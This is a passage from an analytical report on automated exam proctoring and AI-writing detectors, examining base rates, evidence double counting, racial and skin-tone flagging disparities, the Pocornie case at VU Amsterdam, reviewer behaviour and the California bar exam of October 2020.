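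Evidence that the trigger did not already cover can change the estimate a lot. If a phone is visible in the recordings of 20% of flagged students who cheated but only 1% of those who didn't, seeing one multiplies the odds of cheating by 20 and raises the estimate from 11% to 71%. If the recording instead shows a student writing sums on permitted paper each time she looks down, the instructor has good reason to lower the estimate.

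A reviewer needs to know what triggered a flag to judge whether the video adds any evidence. If the software flagged a noise and the video shows the student glancing at the door, the glance is at least a separate observation, although a flatmate coming in would explain both. If the software flagged the glance itself, there is only one observation. An instructor with only a "High" rating and a clip cannot tell which of these happened.

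Double counting can also happen before anyone opens the video. A student who spends much of an exam bent over her paper could get Respondus flags for being missing from the frame, for low face detection and for bad camera positioning. The list would show three problems even though her posture caused all of them. The Review Priority is based on those flags, so a High rating is not a further reason to suspect her.

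### Can the reviewer check what the software detects?

Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer can check the software's work. Coghlan and colleagues argue that this requirement conflicts with how vendors promote their products. ProctorU said in 2020 that its AI helped people identify shadows, whispers and reflections that might otherwise go unnoticed. If the software is meant to find more cheating than a person carefully watching the same recording would, the vendor must want reviewers to place some trust in the output itself.

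Suppose the software flags a faint voice, but the instructor plays the clip several times at full volume and hears only a fan. The instructor can dismiss the flag, which makes the detector's extra sensitivity useless, or count it against the student without being able to confirm it. Listening more carefully won't help, because the software was supposed to detect sounds that careful listeners miss. Coghlan and colleagues expect people to give such output more weight as the technology improves.

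The argument applies only to flags that the instructor still can't confirm after watching the flagged moment. Often, though, the software's only advantage is that it can process every minute of 200 recordings, which no instructor has time to watch. Once it has picked out minute 43, the instructor may clearly see the phone on the desk and confirm the flag.

A reviewer could sometimes reasonably trust a flag without knowing what triggered it, if they knew how often such flags were wrong. Doctors rely on tests that detect things they cannot see, because researchers have measured the tests' error rates. Reviewers of proctoring flags usually have no such measurement.

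Proctorio responds that its software makes no judgements. On its blog, the company says that administrators choose the settings and select which activities they consider suspicious, and that the software just follows those rules. In an earlier guide for exam administrators, Proctorio (2021) said that faculty had "complete control" over what counted as suspicious and that administrators were solely responsible for judging possible violations.

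This is a good answer for flags that an instructor turns off. Coghlan and colleagues accept that instructors can disable or ignore eye tracking, and an instructor who does so never has to interpret an eye movement. But an instructor can decide that head movement should count without knowing how good a sign of cheating it is. The settings do not show whether a flag has a likelihood ratio of 60 or 2.4, and nobody could work that out from one class of 40 students without already knowing who had cheated.

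The person who reviews a flag may not have really chosen the settings. Temple University tells its faculty that the recommended settings are "more than acceptable" and advises them not to use the custom option until they understand how it works. At the University of Pittsburgh, an instructional designer can create the exam profile for the instructor. Both policies are sensible for busy staff, but they make it hard to say that the software only applies the instructor's own idea of suspicious behaviour.

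A stronger defence is that the reviewer has the recording and doesn't need to trust the software. Sometimes this is clearly right. If a different person sits down halfway through the exam and starts typing, the instructor can compare the face with the stored ID picture. The software's threshold doesn't matter here, because such a swap almost never happens in an honest exam. Coghlan and colleagues also count a replaced test-taker among the easy cases. Browser events can be just as clear. Proctorio can store the address and a screenshot of each web page the student opens, so an instructor can see whether the student was reading the answers or closing a software update.

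The defence is much weaker for gaze. A webcam shows that a student's eyes moved down, but usually not what she was looking at. One participant in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025), an interview study, worried about being flagged for looking away when the exam provided scrap paper. Another habitually leaned towards the screen to see better. If the desk is out of frame, a glance at permitted paper can look identical to a glance at a hidden phone. A room scan helps a little, but it only shows what was on the desk during the scan.

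Faint sounds raise a similar problem. If the instructor can hear somebody dictating answers, the recording is enough to decide the case, but a murmur could come from an accomplice, a neighbour's television or the student reading the question to herself. Replaying it only confirms that there was a sound, which the instructor already knew from the flag.

Recordings can also miss cheating. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* points out that in the Twente experiment, people who reviewed the videos caught only one of the six students who had cheated as instructed. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong in a recording should therefore not be too confident that the student didn't cheat.

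### Plagiarism matches and AI-writing scores

Universities already use two other kinds of software that flag possible misconduct, and they differ greatly in how far a reviewer can check them.

| Type of flag | What the reviewer can inspect | What usually remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism match | The student's passage next to its source | Whether the student meant to copy |
| Proctoring flag | The recording at the flagged moment | The exact threshold, the error rates and often the reason for the behaviour |
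| AI-writing score | The student's text | How the student produced the text |

A plagiarism match is the easiest flag to check because the reviewer can read the student's text alongside the document it matched. The reviewer can recognize a properly cited quotation or a stock phrase without knowing how the matching algorithm works. An AI-writing detector provides no matching document. It makes a "statistical guess" from patterns in the language, according to the University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection*. University conduct officers have told a Berkeley researcher that AI cases are replacing plagiarism cases and are "much more difficult to prove", the Los Angeles Times reports.

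Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that universities should not use these detectors at all. Part of their argument is about base rates. They imagine a detector that flags 90% of AI-written papers and 1% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 papers are AI-written, a flag is right 90.9% of the time. If only ten are, a flag is right 47.6% of the time. They argue that because a university cannot know the true number, a score can never show that misconduct is more likely than not, the standard of proof at many universities.

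Recent data make that "never" hard to defend. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran detectors on almost 7,500 applications to a US master's programme. Among people who applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% and Pangram, another commercial detector, 0.3%. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants. If its error rate had stayed at 0.8%, no more than about one in 70 of those flags would be wrong. As Bassett and colleagues could reply, people may now pick up habits from the AI text they read, which would make old essays a poor test of new ones, but human writing would have to have changed enormously to account for 56%.

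The low error rate also depended on a strict threshold. Isley and colleagues counted only essays that GPTZero labelled as AI-written with high confidence. When they also counted lower-confidence labels and essays labelled as mixed, the false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. A lecturer who hears only that "the detector flagged it" doesn't know which standard was used.

Human readers were a weak check on the detector. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would rate the one GPTZero had labeled AI-written as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because GPTZero supplied the labels, this figure measures how far the officers agreed with the detector. But the task is close to the situation Coghlan and colleagues describe,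 in which a reviewer who is probably worse at the task than the software has to decide whether the software is right.

A detector can also be right about the text and still mislead the reviewer about the student. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model reworked the prose of existing abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%, depending on the period. Those flags were technically correct, because AI had changed the texts. But the score could not show whether a person had supplied the ideas and used AI for polish, which some courses allow. An instructor makes the same mistake by inferring from an accurate proctoring flag that a student who looked away was cheating.

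Karr and colleagues also found that the detectors flagged 15% and 9% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The writers of these abstracts may have used AI, or the detectors may have been wrong about some of them. Nobody can tell from the text, and a lecturer with one flagged essay has the same problem.

Some lecturers try to settle the question by running the essay through a second detector or searching it for words that AI models tend to use. Bassett and colleagues object that neither gives independent confirmation, and this is, at least in part, double counting again. In the study by Karr and colleagues, both detectors gave higher scores to texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, and both flagged recent theology abstracts far more often than chemistry ones. If an essay's vocabulary raised the first score, it will probably raise the second as well. An invented reference is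 much better evidence, because the lecturer can check that the cited article doesn't exist. As Bassett and colleagues point out, submitting a made-up source is misconduct whether or not AI wrote it.

A proctoring reviewer has a recording of the exam, and sometimes it is conclusive. When it shows only a glance or a murmur, the reviewer has no error rate to consult, because there is no large collection of exam recordings in which everyone is known to have been honest. AI-writing detectors have almost the opposite weakness. Researchers can use large collections of essays from before ChatGPT to estimate how often a detector is wrong about honest students, but a lecturer has little to inspect in an individual case.

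## Which students are flagged in error

Proctoring software can flag honest students in one group more often than in another, which makes a flag weaker evidence against a student in the first group. Researchers at the University of Louisville measured such differences in real exams that used Respondus software in autumn 2020. Respondus has since announced a new computer vision engine, so instructors can't use the figures to tell how often today's version errs.

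### Respondus Monitor at the University of Louisville

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined Respondus Monitor's reports to instructors on roughly 357 students, using one exam from each of four large science and technology courses. A researcher used a photograph that each student had taken before the exam to place them on a six-step skin-tone scale, and the team later merged the six steps into three groups. The table gives the averages.

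| | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from Frame" flags per exam | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time under a flag | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam in which the software detected a face | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Students with darker skin received 4.88 more flags per exam than students with lighter skin, and most of that gap, 3.96 flags, came from a single type of flag, "Missing from Frame".

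The flags also affected the software's Review Priority ratings. The software rated 82% of sessions Low and 13% High, but students with darker skin were significantly more likely than others to be rated Medium or High. The results were similar for self-reported race. On a scale from 1 for Low to 3 for High, Black students averaged 1.60 and White students 1.23. No other two racial groups differed significantly.

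Sex alone made little difference. The software detected men's faces slightly less often than women's, although earlier research on face analysis would suggest the opposite. But among women, the software was 5.6 times more likely to flag the 24 with darker skin than those with lighter skin, which is good evidence of a problem for darker-skinned women. For the 17 men with darker skin, most differences from other groups were not statistically significant. With so few men, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it is weak evidence that darker-skinned men were unaffected.

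In a group of only 41 people, a few can also shift the average. One student in the sample had 57 flags, which would add about 1.4 to the average of a group that size. The team's statistical tests compare ranks, so extreme cases affect them much less. The claim that darker-skinned students received more flags is therefore safer than the claim that they received five times as many.

### Behaviour, lighting or the detector

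More flags do not necessarily mean more wrong flags. Students with darker skin might have cheated more, left the camera's view more often or had worse internet connections. To check for these explanations, Yoder-Himes and colleagues watched the 298 recordings that were still available.

They saw possible cheating in 12 of them, such as a student repeatedly looking off camera or talking to somebody about the exam. None of the 12 was Black, and nine were White. More than a tenth of all students had noise or another person in the background, with no clear difference between groups. Students of every skin tone leaned on their hands, moved too close to the camera or left the frame.

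The comparison of which students left the camera's view is less conclusive than it looks, because the team recorded whether each student ever left but not how often. The team also didn't check individual flags against the recordings, so the study measures unequal flagging, not the share of flags that were wrong.

Even so, a faulty detector is the most likely explanation. If the detector had worked equally well for everyone, darker-skinned students would have had to hide or turn away their faces for an additional 14% of the exam, and the researchers saw no sign that they did.

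Lighting may have contributed. Students with darker or medium skin were more likely than students with lighter skin to have a lamp or window behind them or to the side rather than in front. But the difference was small, and the position of the light did not predict flags across the whole sample. Lighting also didn't differ significantly by race, although flags did.

The evidence on internet connections is more limited. Students with darker skin had slightly more interruptions, and women with darker skin had significantly more than any other group. But students with slow connections often had no recording and were left out of the data, so the study may have missed the students whose connections caused the most trouble.

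The coding of skin tone was imprecise too. When two researchers rated the same 40 photographs, they chose the same step only 47% of the time, though they were almost always within one step of each other. Lighting is another problem, and merging the steps doesn't solve it. The photographs came from the exam session itself, and a dim room can make a student look darker in a photograph and also make them harder for the software to detect. Some of the link between skin tone and flags could therefore be due to dim rooms. The results by race help here because students reported their own race, so it doesn't depend on the photograph.

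The 12 recordings with possible cheating also allow a rough check of the ranking. The software had rated eight of them Low, two Medium and two High. An instructor who opened only the High sessions would have missed ten of the 12, and at least half of the 12 students had no more than two flags. The sample is tiny, and the researchers judged from video, so some of these students may have been honest. They also counted doubtful cases as no cheating, so they may have missed other students who cheated. But the results give little reason to think that a Low rating means a student did not cheat, and the researchers suggest that the software may be more useful for deterring cheating than for detecting it.

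The team did not ask what instructors did with the flags, so the study cannot show whether human review corrected the errors. University records listed three cases in which the software supported a cheating report and none in which it was the main evidence. But some instructors said that they and others often relied on flags to identify cheating and rarely reported those cases to the university.

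### Why lighting makes bias hard to predict

In Respondus's own test, from April 2022, Klum and Smetters found a much smaller gap. In videos with normal lighting, no skin tone had a higher rate of wrong "missing" flags than all the others. In dark videos, people with the darkest skin had a significantly higher rate. The rates for men and women did not differ.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Respondus may have improved the software between 2020 and 2022. The people in its test videos were also talking to a camera, while the Louisville students were taking exams, and that difference could matter a lot because several small problems can together make the detector fail.

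Suppose a detector counts a face as present at a confidence of 60 or more, and every student starts at 95 in good light. Resting a chin on a hand lowers any student's score by 15 points. Dim light lowers a lighter-skinned student's score by 15 points and a darker-skinned student's by 25, because the picture has less contrast. These numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. In dim light alone, the students score 80 and 70, and the software detects both. If they also rest their chins on their hands, they score 65 and 55, and the software reports only the darker-skinned student missing. A test in which nobody rests a chin on a hand, like the one Klum and Smetters ran, would find no difference in whether the two are detected.

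They also write that the effect of skin tone disappears once they control for lighting. Engineers can use this finding to see where the detector fails, and students can use it to avoid the problem. But controlling for lighting estimates what would happen if everyone had a well-lit room, while a university wants to know what happens in the rooms its students have. At Louisville, students with darker skin tended to have worse lighting.

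Respondus recommends that students take exams in well-lit rooms. Yoder-Himes and colleagues support this on technical grounds but argue that it could lower Black students' performance through stereotype threat, the anxiety of possibly confirming a negative stereotype about one's group. If a Black student has to point a lamp at her face before the software can detect it, she starts the exam reminded that the software works less well for people like her. The researchers did not compare exam results, so the effect on grades in this setting remains a hypothesis.

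Better face detectors may reduce the need for a lamp. Klum and Smetters report that new algorithms, still being tested in 2022, cut errors on the same videos from 92 to eight. But they add that instructors generally want an alert when a room is very dark, even if the software can detect the face.

Photographs taken outside exams are an imperfect substitute for exam recordings. In October 2023 the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws ran Proctorio's face detection on a database of images and found that it worked significantly worse on Black faces, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). Proctorio objected that none of the images came from a webcam. It makes a similar objection to tests that use FairFace, a public collection of face photographs, because the collection includes children, cartoons and people deliberately hiding their faces.

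Proctorio is right that such a test cannot give an error rate for exams. But unsuitable photographs explain a difference between groups less well, since they should make detection harder for everyone unless the photographs of Black people happened to be worse. Proctorio also would not show RTL Nieuws the outside audit it relies on.

Another test on FairFace found no difference by race or sex. HackerRank, whose software monitors job candidates by webcam during tests, ran its detector on FairFace photographs in June 2024 because it did not have enough suitable data of its own. HackerRank (2024), the published audit summary, reports that the proportion of images not flagged was 1.000 in every racial group and for both sexes. The outside auditor, BABL AI, accepted the company's evidence but warned that the test data were limited in amount and quality. The result is encouraging, but photographs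 collected from Flickr are weak evidence of how the detector treats a candidate at a badly lit desk.

### When the software compares faces

All of these tests concern face detection. Software that also uses face recognition can make a more damaging mistake, because a failed match suggests that somebody else is taking the exam.

*Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg et al., 2022) tested face-api.js, the face recognition model in Examplify, which 99 of the 180 US law schools surveyed used. Examplify compares the student with an existing photograph before the exam and, if the administrator has chosen the setting, again during it. Because face-api.js is free and public, the researchers could run it on several sets of photographs alongside newer alternatives. They found significant accuracy problems in all the models and worrying differences between races.

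Burgess and colleagues used photographs labeled by race but not by skin tone. They note evidence that skin tone affects accuracy more than race does, and that race is only a proxy for it. A racial gap in such data could come from skin tone or from differences in how each group was photographed, and its size may differ in students' webcam pictures.

Even a small error rate matters when checks are repeated. If each comparison has a 2% chance of wrongly failing an honest student and the software makes 20 independent comparisons, about 33% of honest students will fail at least one. In practice, the comparisons are not independent, because a student keeps the same face, camera and lamp throughout the exam. The failures will therefore be concentrated among fewer students, some of whom will fail repeatedly, and six failed matches may all result from one badly placed lamp.

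### Disability, glasses and shared rooms

The software could plausibly flag disabled and neurodivergent students in error, but it is hard to find out how often it does. The Louisville sample included some students with disabilities, such as vision impairments that can affect how far a student sits from the screen, but too few for Yoder-Himes and colleagues to analyse. A condition that affects 1% of students would appear only three or four times among 357, so they recommend collecting data across several universities. HackerRank's audit did not test for disability.

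Some errors are nevertheless very plausible. A student with ADHD may move around more than her classmates, and a student with tics may turn her head or make sounds. A blind student may not face the screen, and her screen reader may read aloud throughout the exam. Any of these can trigger a flag even when the detectors work correctly. Interviews with disabled students, like those mentioned earlier, can show that students encounter or fear such problems, but not how often the problems occur.

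Comparing students with their class can also count approved extra time against them. BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens*, a page announcing a talk against proctoring, argues that flags for abnormalities contain ableist assumptions about which bodies and behaviours are normal. If a class averages 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, a student who uses the 90 minutes her university granted her could gain three points under the scoring idea in Respondus's patent. A vendor or instructor can prevent this by leaving her out of the comparison, but only if they know about the extra time.

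A single error rate for "disabled students" would not help much. A student who can barely move might get fewer flags than average, while a student with tics gets many more, and their average might look normal.

There is more agreement about why glasses cause errors than data on how often they do. Proctorio says that glare can make its camera check fail. Klum and Smetters say that Respondus tries to keep error rates equal across characteristics that include glasses, but they published results only for gender, age and skin tone.

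Students who share a room can also be flagged in error. If a brother walks behind the desk, the software can flag a second face, and a student with no room of her own cannot easily prevent this. The Louisville researchers found that background noise and interruptions were common, but they did not report whether the students who had them received more flags.

### Robin Pocornie and VU Amsterdam

Glasses were also part of the explanation in a Dutch case about whether proctoring software had worked poorly for a student because of her skin colour. Robin Pocornie, a Black student of bioinformatics, took exams at VU Amsterdam under Proctorio in 2020-21. She complained about difficulty getting into the exams and staying in them, which depended on the same kind of face detection that produces flags, though nobody accused her of cheating. She said that she regularly saw the messages "face not found"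 and "room too dark", that the software logged her out several times, and that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face.

In an interim opinion in December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which hears discrimination complaints, found enough evidence to presume discrimination. VU then had to show that it had not discriminated. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), no earlier complaint about an algorithm had led to such a presumption.

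Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software herself. Under rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a person in that position can support a presumption of discrimination with more general data. She could therefore rely on research showing that face detection tends to work less well on darker skin, and on the undisputed fact that she had sometimes run into trouble. VU replied that the supplier's external study had found no discrimination and that its own logs showed no unusual number of problems. Neither answer satisfied the Institute, because it could not inspect the unpublished study and VU had not compared Pocornie closely enough with other students. It gave VU ten weeks to provide more information.

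VU then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, analysed the report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which was supporting Pocornie. In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the group says the report failed to prove the software was not discriminatory. It also regrets that the Institute judged only Pocornie's case, not how the software worked in general.

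In October 2023 the Institute ruled in VU's favor on the software. It accepted that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, and that her slow verification in one exam and her restart had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) also quotes the Institute's caution that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. The ruling was not binding, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color*.

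According to Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Pocornie entered 15 exams, 14 of them in a minute or less and one in two minutes. In the two-minute case, the camera check failed and she talked to a support agent by chat. Proctorio says that her glasses caused the failure, that she said so in the chat, and that she passed the check after adjusting or removing them. Because a chat opens automatically after a failed check and the company found no other transcripts, it concludes that she passed in two attempts or fewer in the other exams.

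The logs are strong evidence against the version of the complaint in which the software repeatedly kept Pocornie out of her exams for ten minutes while her classmates got in immediately, because the entry times would show this. They also show that her delays were short, whatever caused them.

The entry times are much weaker evidence about the lamp. If Pocornie passed within a minute because she had learned to put a light in front of her face, the log would record a quick, normal entry. After the ruling she repeated that she had needed the light and her white classmates had not. Entry times cannot settle that, because they measure how long the check took, not what a student had to do beforehand to pass it.

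The explanation about Pocornie's glasses also doesn't rule out skin colour as a factor. Removing them may have solved the problem, but glare and low contrast can together cause the check to fail. Testing whether skin colour contributed would have required repeating the check with a white student in the same chair, with the same glasses, laptop and lamp. Comparing Pocornie with all the other students in the exam doesn't isolate the effect of skin colour, especially if some of them had trouble for unrelated reasons.

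VU did lose on how it handled her complaint. It let seven months pass, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). The Institute did not blame VU for failing to check the software for bias beforehand, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on information from Proctorio. In its statement *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure and reconsider whether it could use remote testing responsibly. If the university had acted in the first week, it could have asked Pocornie to repeat the camera check in her own room, with and without the lamp.

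## How often flagged exams are reviewed and what reviewers find

Human reviewers can correct a wrong flag only if they open the recording, and two American figures suggest that flagged recordings often go unopened. In 2021 the proctoring company ProctorU said that schools and testing bodies reviewed about 11% of flagged sessions. Auditors at the University of Iowa found a rate of 14% for part of the university's online teaching in autumn 2019. The two figures measure different things, and later accounts have blurred the difference.

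### What the 11% and the 14% count

Schools and testing bodies reviewed about 11% of the test sessions that AI tools had marked as suspicious, according to a press release announcing that the company would stop selling fully automated proctoring (ProctorU, 2021). The release doesn't give the number of sessions or the period they cover. It also doesn't define a review, so an instructor who watched ten seconds of a recording may count the same as one who watched all of it.

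ProctorU also had a commercial reason to publish a low number, because it sells human proctors and was moving its remaining customers to them. Its parent company, Meazure Learning, still promotes human proctors over software. *What Human Proctors Offer That Software Can't*, updated in April 2026, warns that AI models generate up to 30% false positives. But ProctorU was also admitting that customers mostly did not use one of its products as intended, which a company is unlikely to invent. The figure is probably roughly right for ProctorU's customers at the time, but nobody outside the company can check it.

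According to *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020), an Iowa university's distance education department offered to review Proctorio alerts for instructors, but 73% of the instructors declined. In their courses, only 14% of alerts were reviewed, compared with over 90% in the courses of the other 27%.

The 14% rate that people quote covers only one of the two groups of instructors. If both groups received similar numbers of alerts, the rate for the whole university was about 35% (0.73 × 14% + 0.27 × 90%), which is still low but more than twice as high.

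ProctorU's release describes the Iowa result as 14% of flagged test sessions, although the auditors counted alerts. EFF reports both results as shares of faculty members. The percentage reviewed can vary widely depending on the unit. If every flagged session has five alerts and instructors open one in each session, 100% of instructors have reviewed something and 100% of sessions have had some review, but only 20% of alerts have been reviewed.

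Neither figure establishes EFF's conclusion that instructors have clearly been punishing students over flags without watching the video. An instructor who never opens a flag may also never act on it. That would not hurt honest students, but misconduct could go undetected, as Iowa's auditors warned. EFF's concern has some basis, since some instructors at Louisville said that they and their colleagues relied on flags and seldom reported those cases. But neither ProctorU nor the auditors counted penalties that followed an unwatched recording, so we don't know how often this happens.

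Iowa responded by making departmental review the default. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020) recommended procedures for reviewing alerts consistently, and the Iowa Board of Regents (2022) listed the follow-up as closed. That closure does not show that the review rate was measured again. Still, the gap between 14% and 90% is good evidence that it matters who is responsible for review. Instructors who accepted help may have differed from those who refused it, but department staff did the reviewing for those who accepted.

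*Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) surveyed 125 educators at George Washington University, 26 of whom had used proctoring tools in 2020-21. Only ten of the 26 said their tool had reported any potential cheating. The others may have checked and found nothing, or they may not have checked. Sixteen of the 26 thought the tools caught at most half of all cheating, so they had little reason to spend time reviewing the results. Two suspected that some of their students had cheated but could not identify them.

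These numbers are all several years old and come from one vendor and two universities. EFF has called on vendors to publish how many videos people review and how many flags reviewers dismiss at each stage. Regular reports of these figures would be more useful than either of the widely cited percentages.

### How many hours a large course would need

Lack of time is an obvious reason not to review flagged exams. The experts consulted for *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams* (2021) all agreed that it is almost impossible to review every video by hand, since several hundred students may take the same exam.

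ProctorU estimates that an instructor could need nine hours to review a 60-minute exam taken by 150 students. That is 3.6 minutes per student, or 6% of the 150 hours of footage, so even this estimate assumes that the instructor skips nearly all of the video.

A simple formula gives the workload for other cases:

Hours = number of students × share of sessions opened × minutes spent on each ÷ 60

Suppose a course has 400 students taking a 60-minute exam, and the software flags 20% of the sessions, with five flags in each. Suppose also that a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, finding the moment, watching a little before and after it, and writing a note.

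| Method | Sessions opened | Minutes per session | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch every recording in full | 400 | 60 | 400 |
| Skim every recording at ProctorU's pace | 400 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Watch flagged recordings in full | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Watch only the flagged moments | 80 | 10 | about 13 |

With three such exams in a term, watching the flagged recordings in full takes 240 hours, or six working weeks. Watching only the flagged moments takes 40 hours, which a department could perhaps divide among teaching assistants, but leaves the other 50 minutes of each recording unwatched.

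Full viewing also finds few cheats when cheating is rare. If eight of the 400 students cheat and the software flags five of them along with 75 honest students, watching every flagged recording takes 16 hours per flagged cheat, even if the reviewer recognises all five. An instructor who gives up after the first ten recordings isn't necessarily lazy, because all ten may well show harmless behaviour such as head-scratching.

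AI can shorten the review of exam recordings. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), the teaching team used a model that can interpret video to find suspicious segments in recordings of a makeup exam, then joined those segments into one short clip. This cut the checking time from about an hour per recording to about a minute. The team used this method for only that one exam. It saves time because reviewers watch only the segments the model selects, so it depends on the model selecting the right ones.

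### What reviewers found at the University of Twente

Unlike a university, the researchers in the Twente experiment knew which students had cheated. Bergmans and colleagues paid the 30 students to take a test modelled on one they had already sat. Six were to cheat, using methods they chose themselves. Five were to act nervous by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual, to test whether this misled the software. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

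Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, one reviewer per student. They did not know which role each student had, but they could see what Proctorio had marked.

| | Caught, of 6 who cheated | Suspected, of 24 who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Proctorio, default settings | 0 | 0 |
| Human reviewers | 1 | 1 |

The software did not mistake any nervous students for cheats, but it did not identify anyone as cheating. The reviewers caught one of the cheats and suspected one honest student, so half of their accusations were correct.

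Proctorio's suspicion level determined how much of each recording the reviewers were meant to watch. Above 30, they had to review the whole video. From 21 to 30, they clicked on the peaks that Proctorio had marked, and at 20 or below they only spot-checked the video. Of the 40 recorded attempts, 20 fell into the top group, 12 into the middle and eight into the bottom.

This rule explains some of the misses. One student who cheated scored 13, so a reviewer checked only parts of the recording. Two others scored no higher than 25, and their reviewers looked at the peaks. The other three scored above 30, but reviewers still cleared two of them. They caught the third, who had tried to switch screens during the exam and been locked out by the software several times. This left a record of six separate attempts, more than most students who cheat would leave.

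The reviewers didn't stick to the rule either. They reported that watching an entire recording was very boring and that they couldn't concentrate for long, and all of them switched to clicking through the highlights in the incident report. This is understandable with 80 recordings to review, but it meant that what they saw depended increasingly on what the software had marked. If it had marked a harmless cough but not a conversation ten minutes later, a reviewer clicking through the highlights would miss the conversation.

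The recordings limited what even an attentive reviewer could see. Laptop cameras showed students only from the chest up, so a phone or notes could be hidden below the frame. Many room scans were too blurry to use or left out the desk, and some ID pictures were too unclear to identify the student. The reviewers found innocent explanations for many flags, such as noise from outside or a student working on paper. They did reasonably well at recognizing honest students, clearing 23 of the 24.

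Six cheaters are too few to give a reliable detection rate. If Proctorio detected 30% of students who cheat like these, it would still miss all six about 12% of the time. The test also had no stakes, so the students may have cheated more calmly than real candidates would, making them harder to spot. The participants were all volunteers from a student body that mostly disliked proctoring, and some may have enjoyed trying to beat it. The six could also compare plans beforehand.

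The most important limit is the technical skill of the six students who cheated, since students of history or nursing would find some of their methods harder. But an earlier, informal test at Twente found that old-fashioned methods such as cheat sheets were also almost undetectable, so less skilled students would not necessarily get caught. Crude cheating, such as two friends sitting side by side, should be easy to see, but none of the six tried it. Bergmans and colleagues extend their conclusions to proctoring in general because they considered Proctorio typical of the best available tools. A test of one product in one year does not support so broad a conclusion, especially now that vendors have changed their detectors.

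Bergmans and colleagues call online proctoring a placebo, because most of the participants believed it would deter cheating even though it caught almost nobody. They cite some support for a deterrent effect from Dendir and Maxwell, who found that average scores in two online courses fell by 10% to 20% after the courses introduced Respondus Monitor. Less cheating would explain the fall, though anxiety could account for part of it. A recording that nobody reviews may therefore still discourage cheating, as long as students don't know that nobody reviews it. But without a review, an honest student whom the software flagged won't be cleared.

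Even professional reviewers often fail to reject false alerts. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake typing alerts to clean sessions of the Duolingo English Test without telling the proctors. The proctors reviewed every fake alert but rejected only 50% of them, and 71% in a second trial under stricter guidelines.

### The California bar exam of October 2020

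In October 2020, California held its bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, online for the first time, using ExamSoft software. The case is unusually well documented, and people reviewed the flags. The totals are as of 8 January 2021 and come from two ABA Journal articles, *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* and *California releases bar exam results*.

| Stage | Examinees |
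|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 |
| Received a violation notice | 432 |
| Notice not affirmed | 376 |
| Still pending | 6 |
| Notice affirmed | 47 |

The last three rows add up to 429, not 432. That is the number of notices given in Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021), so the difference is probably due to counting.

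The software flagged 36% of online examinees, and the State Bar eventually upheld a violation against about 1.5% of those flagged. The first stage of review cleared 2,758 people. The State Bar then dropped 87% of the notices it had sent, so the first stage had let through several hundred accusations that a second, closer review could not support.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020), staff upheld a notice only on "clear and convincing evidence", so some of the 376 examinees whose notices were "not affirmed" may have broken a rule without leaving enough proof. Not all of the 47 whose notices were "affirmed" had cheated. Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021) reports that their offences included leaving the camera's view and having food or drink in the room.

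People disagree about how careful the first review was. The State Bar said its staff had reviewed the flagged videos before any notices went out, and ExamSoft said a human proctor had also gone through each recording without knowing what the AI had found. Erin Joyce, a lawyer for several of the accused, believed the State Bar had skipped human review to send notices faster. Her claim is hard to accept as true of the whole process, because 3,190 flags were reduced to 432 notices. But some notices are nearly as hard to reconcile with a careful review. One of Joyce's clients learned that the software had deemed him "not present" during sessions he had completed, although anyone watching a usable recording should have seen him there. The State Bar later exonerated him.

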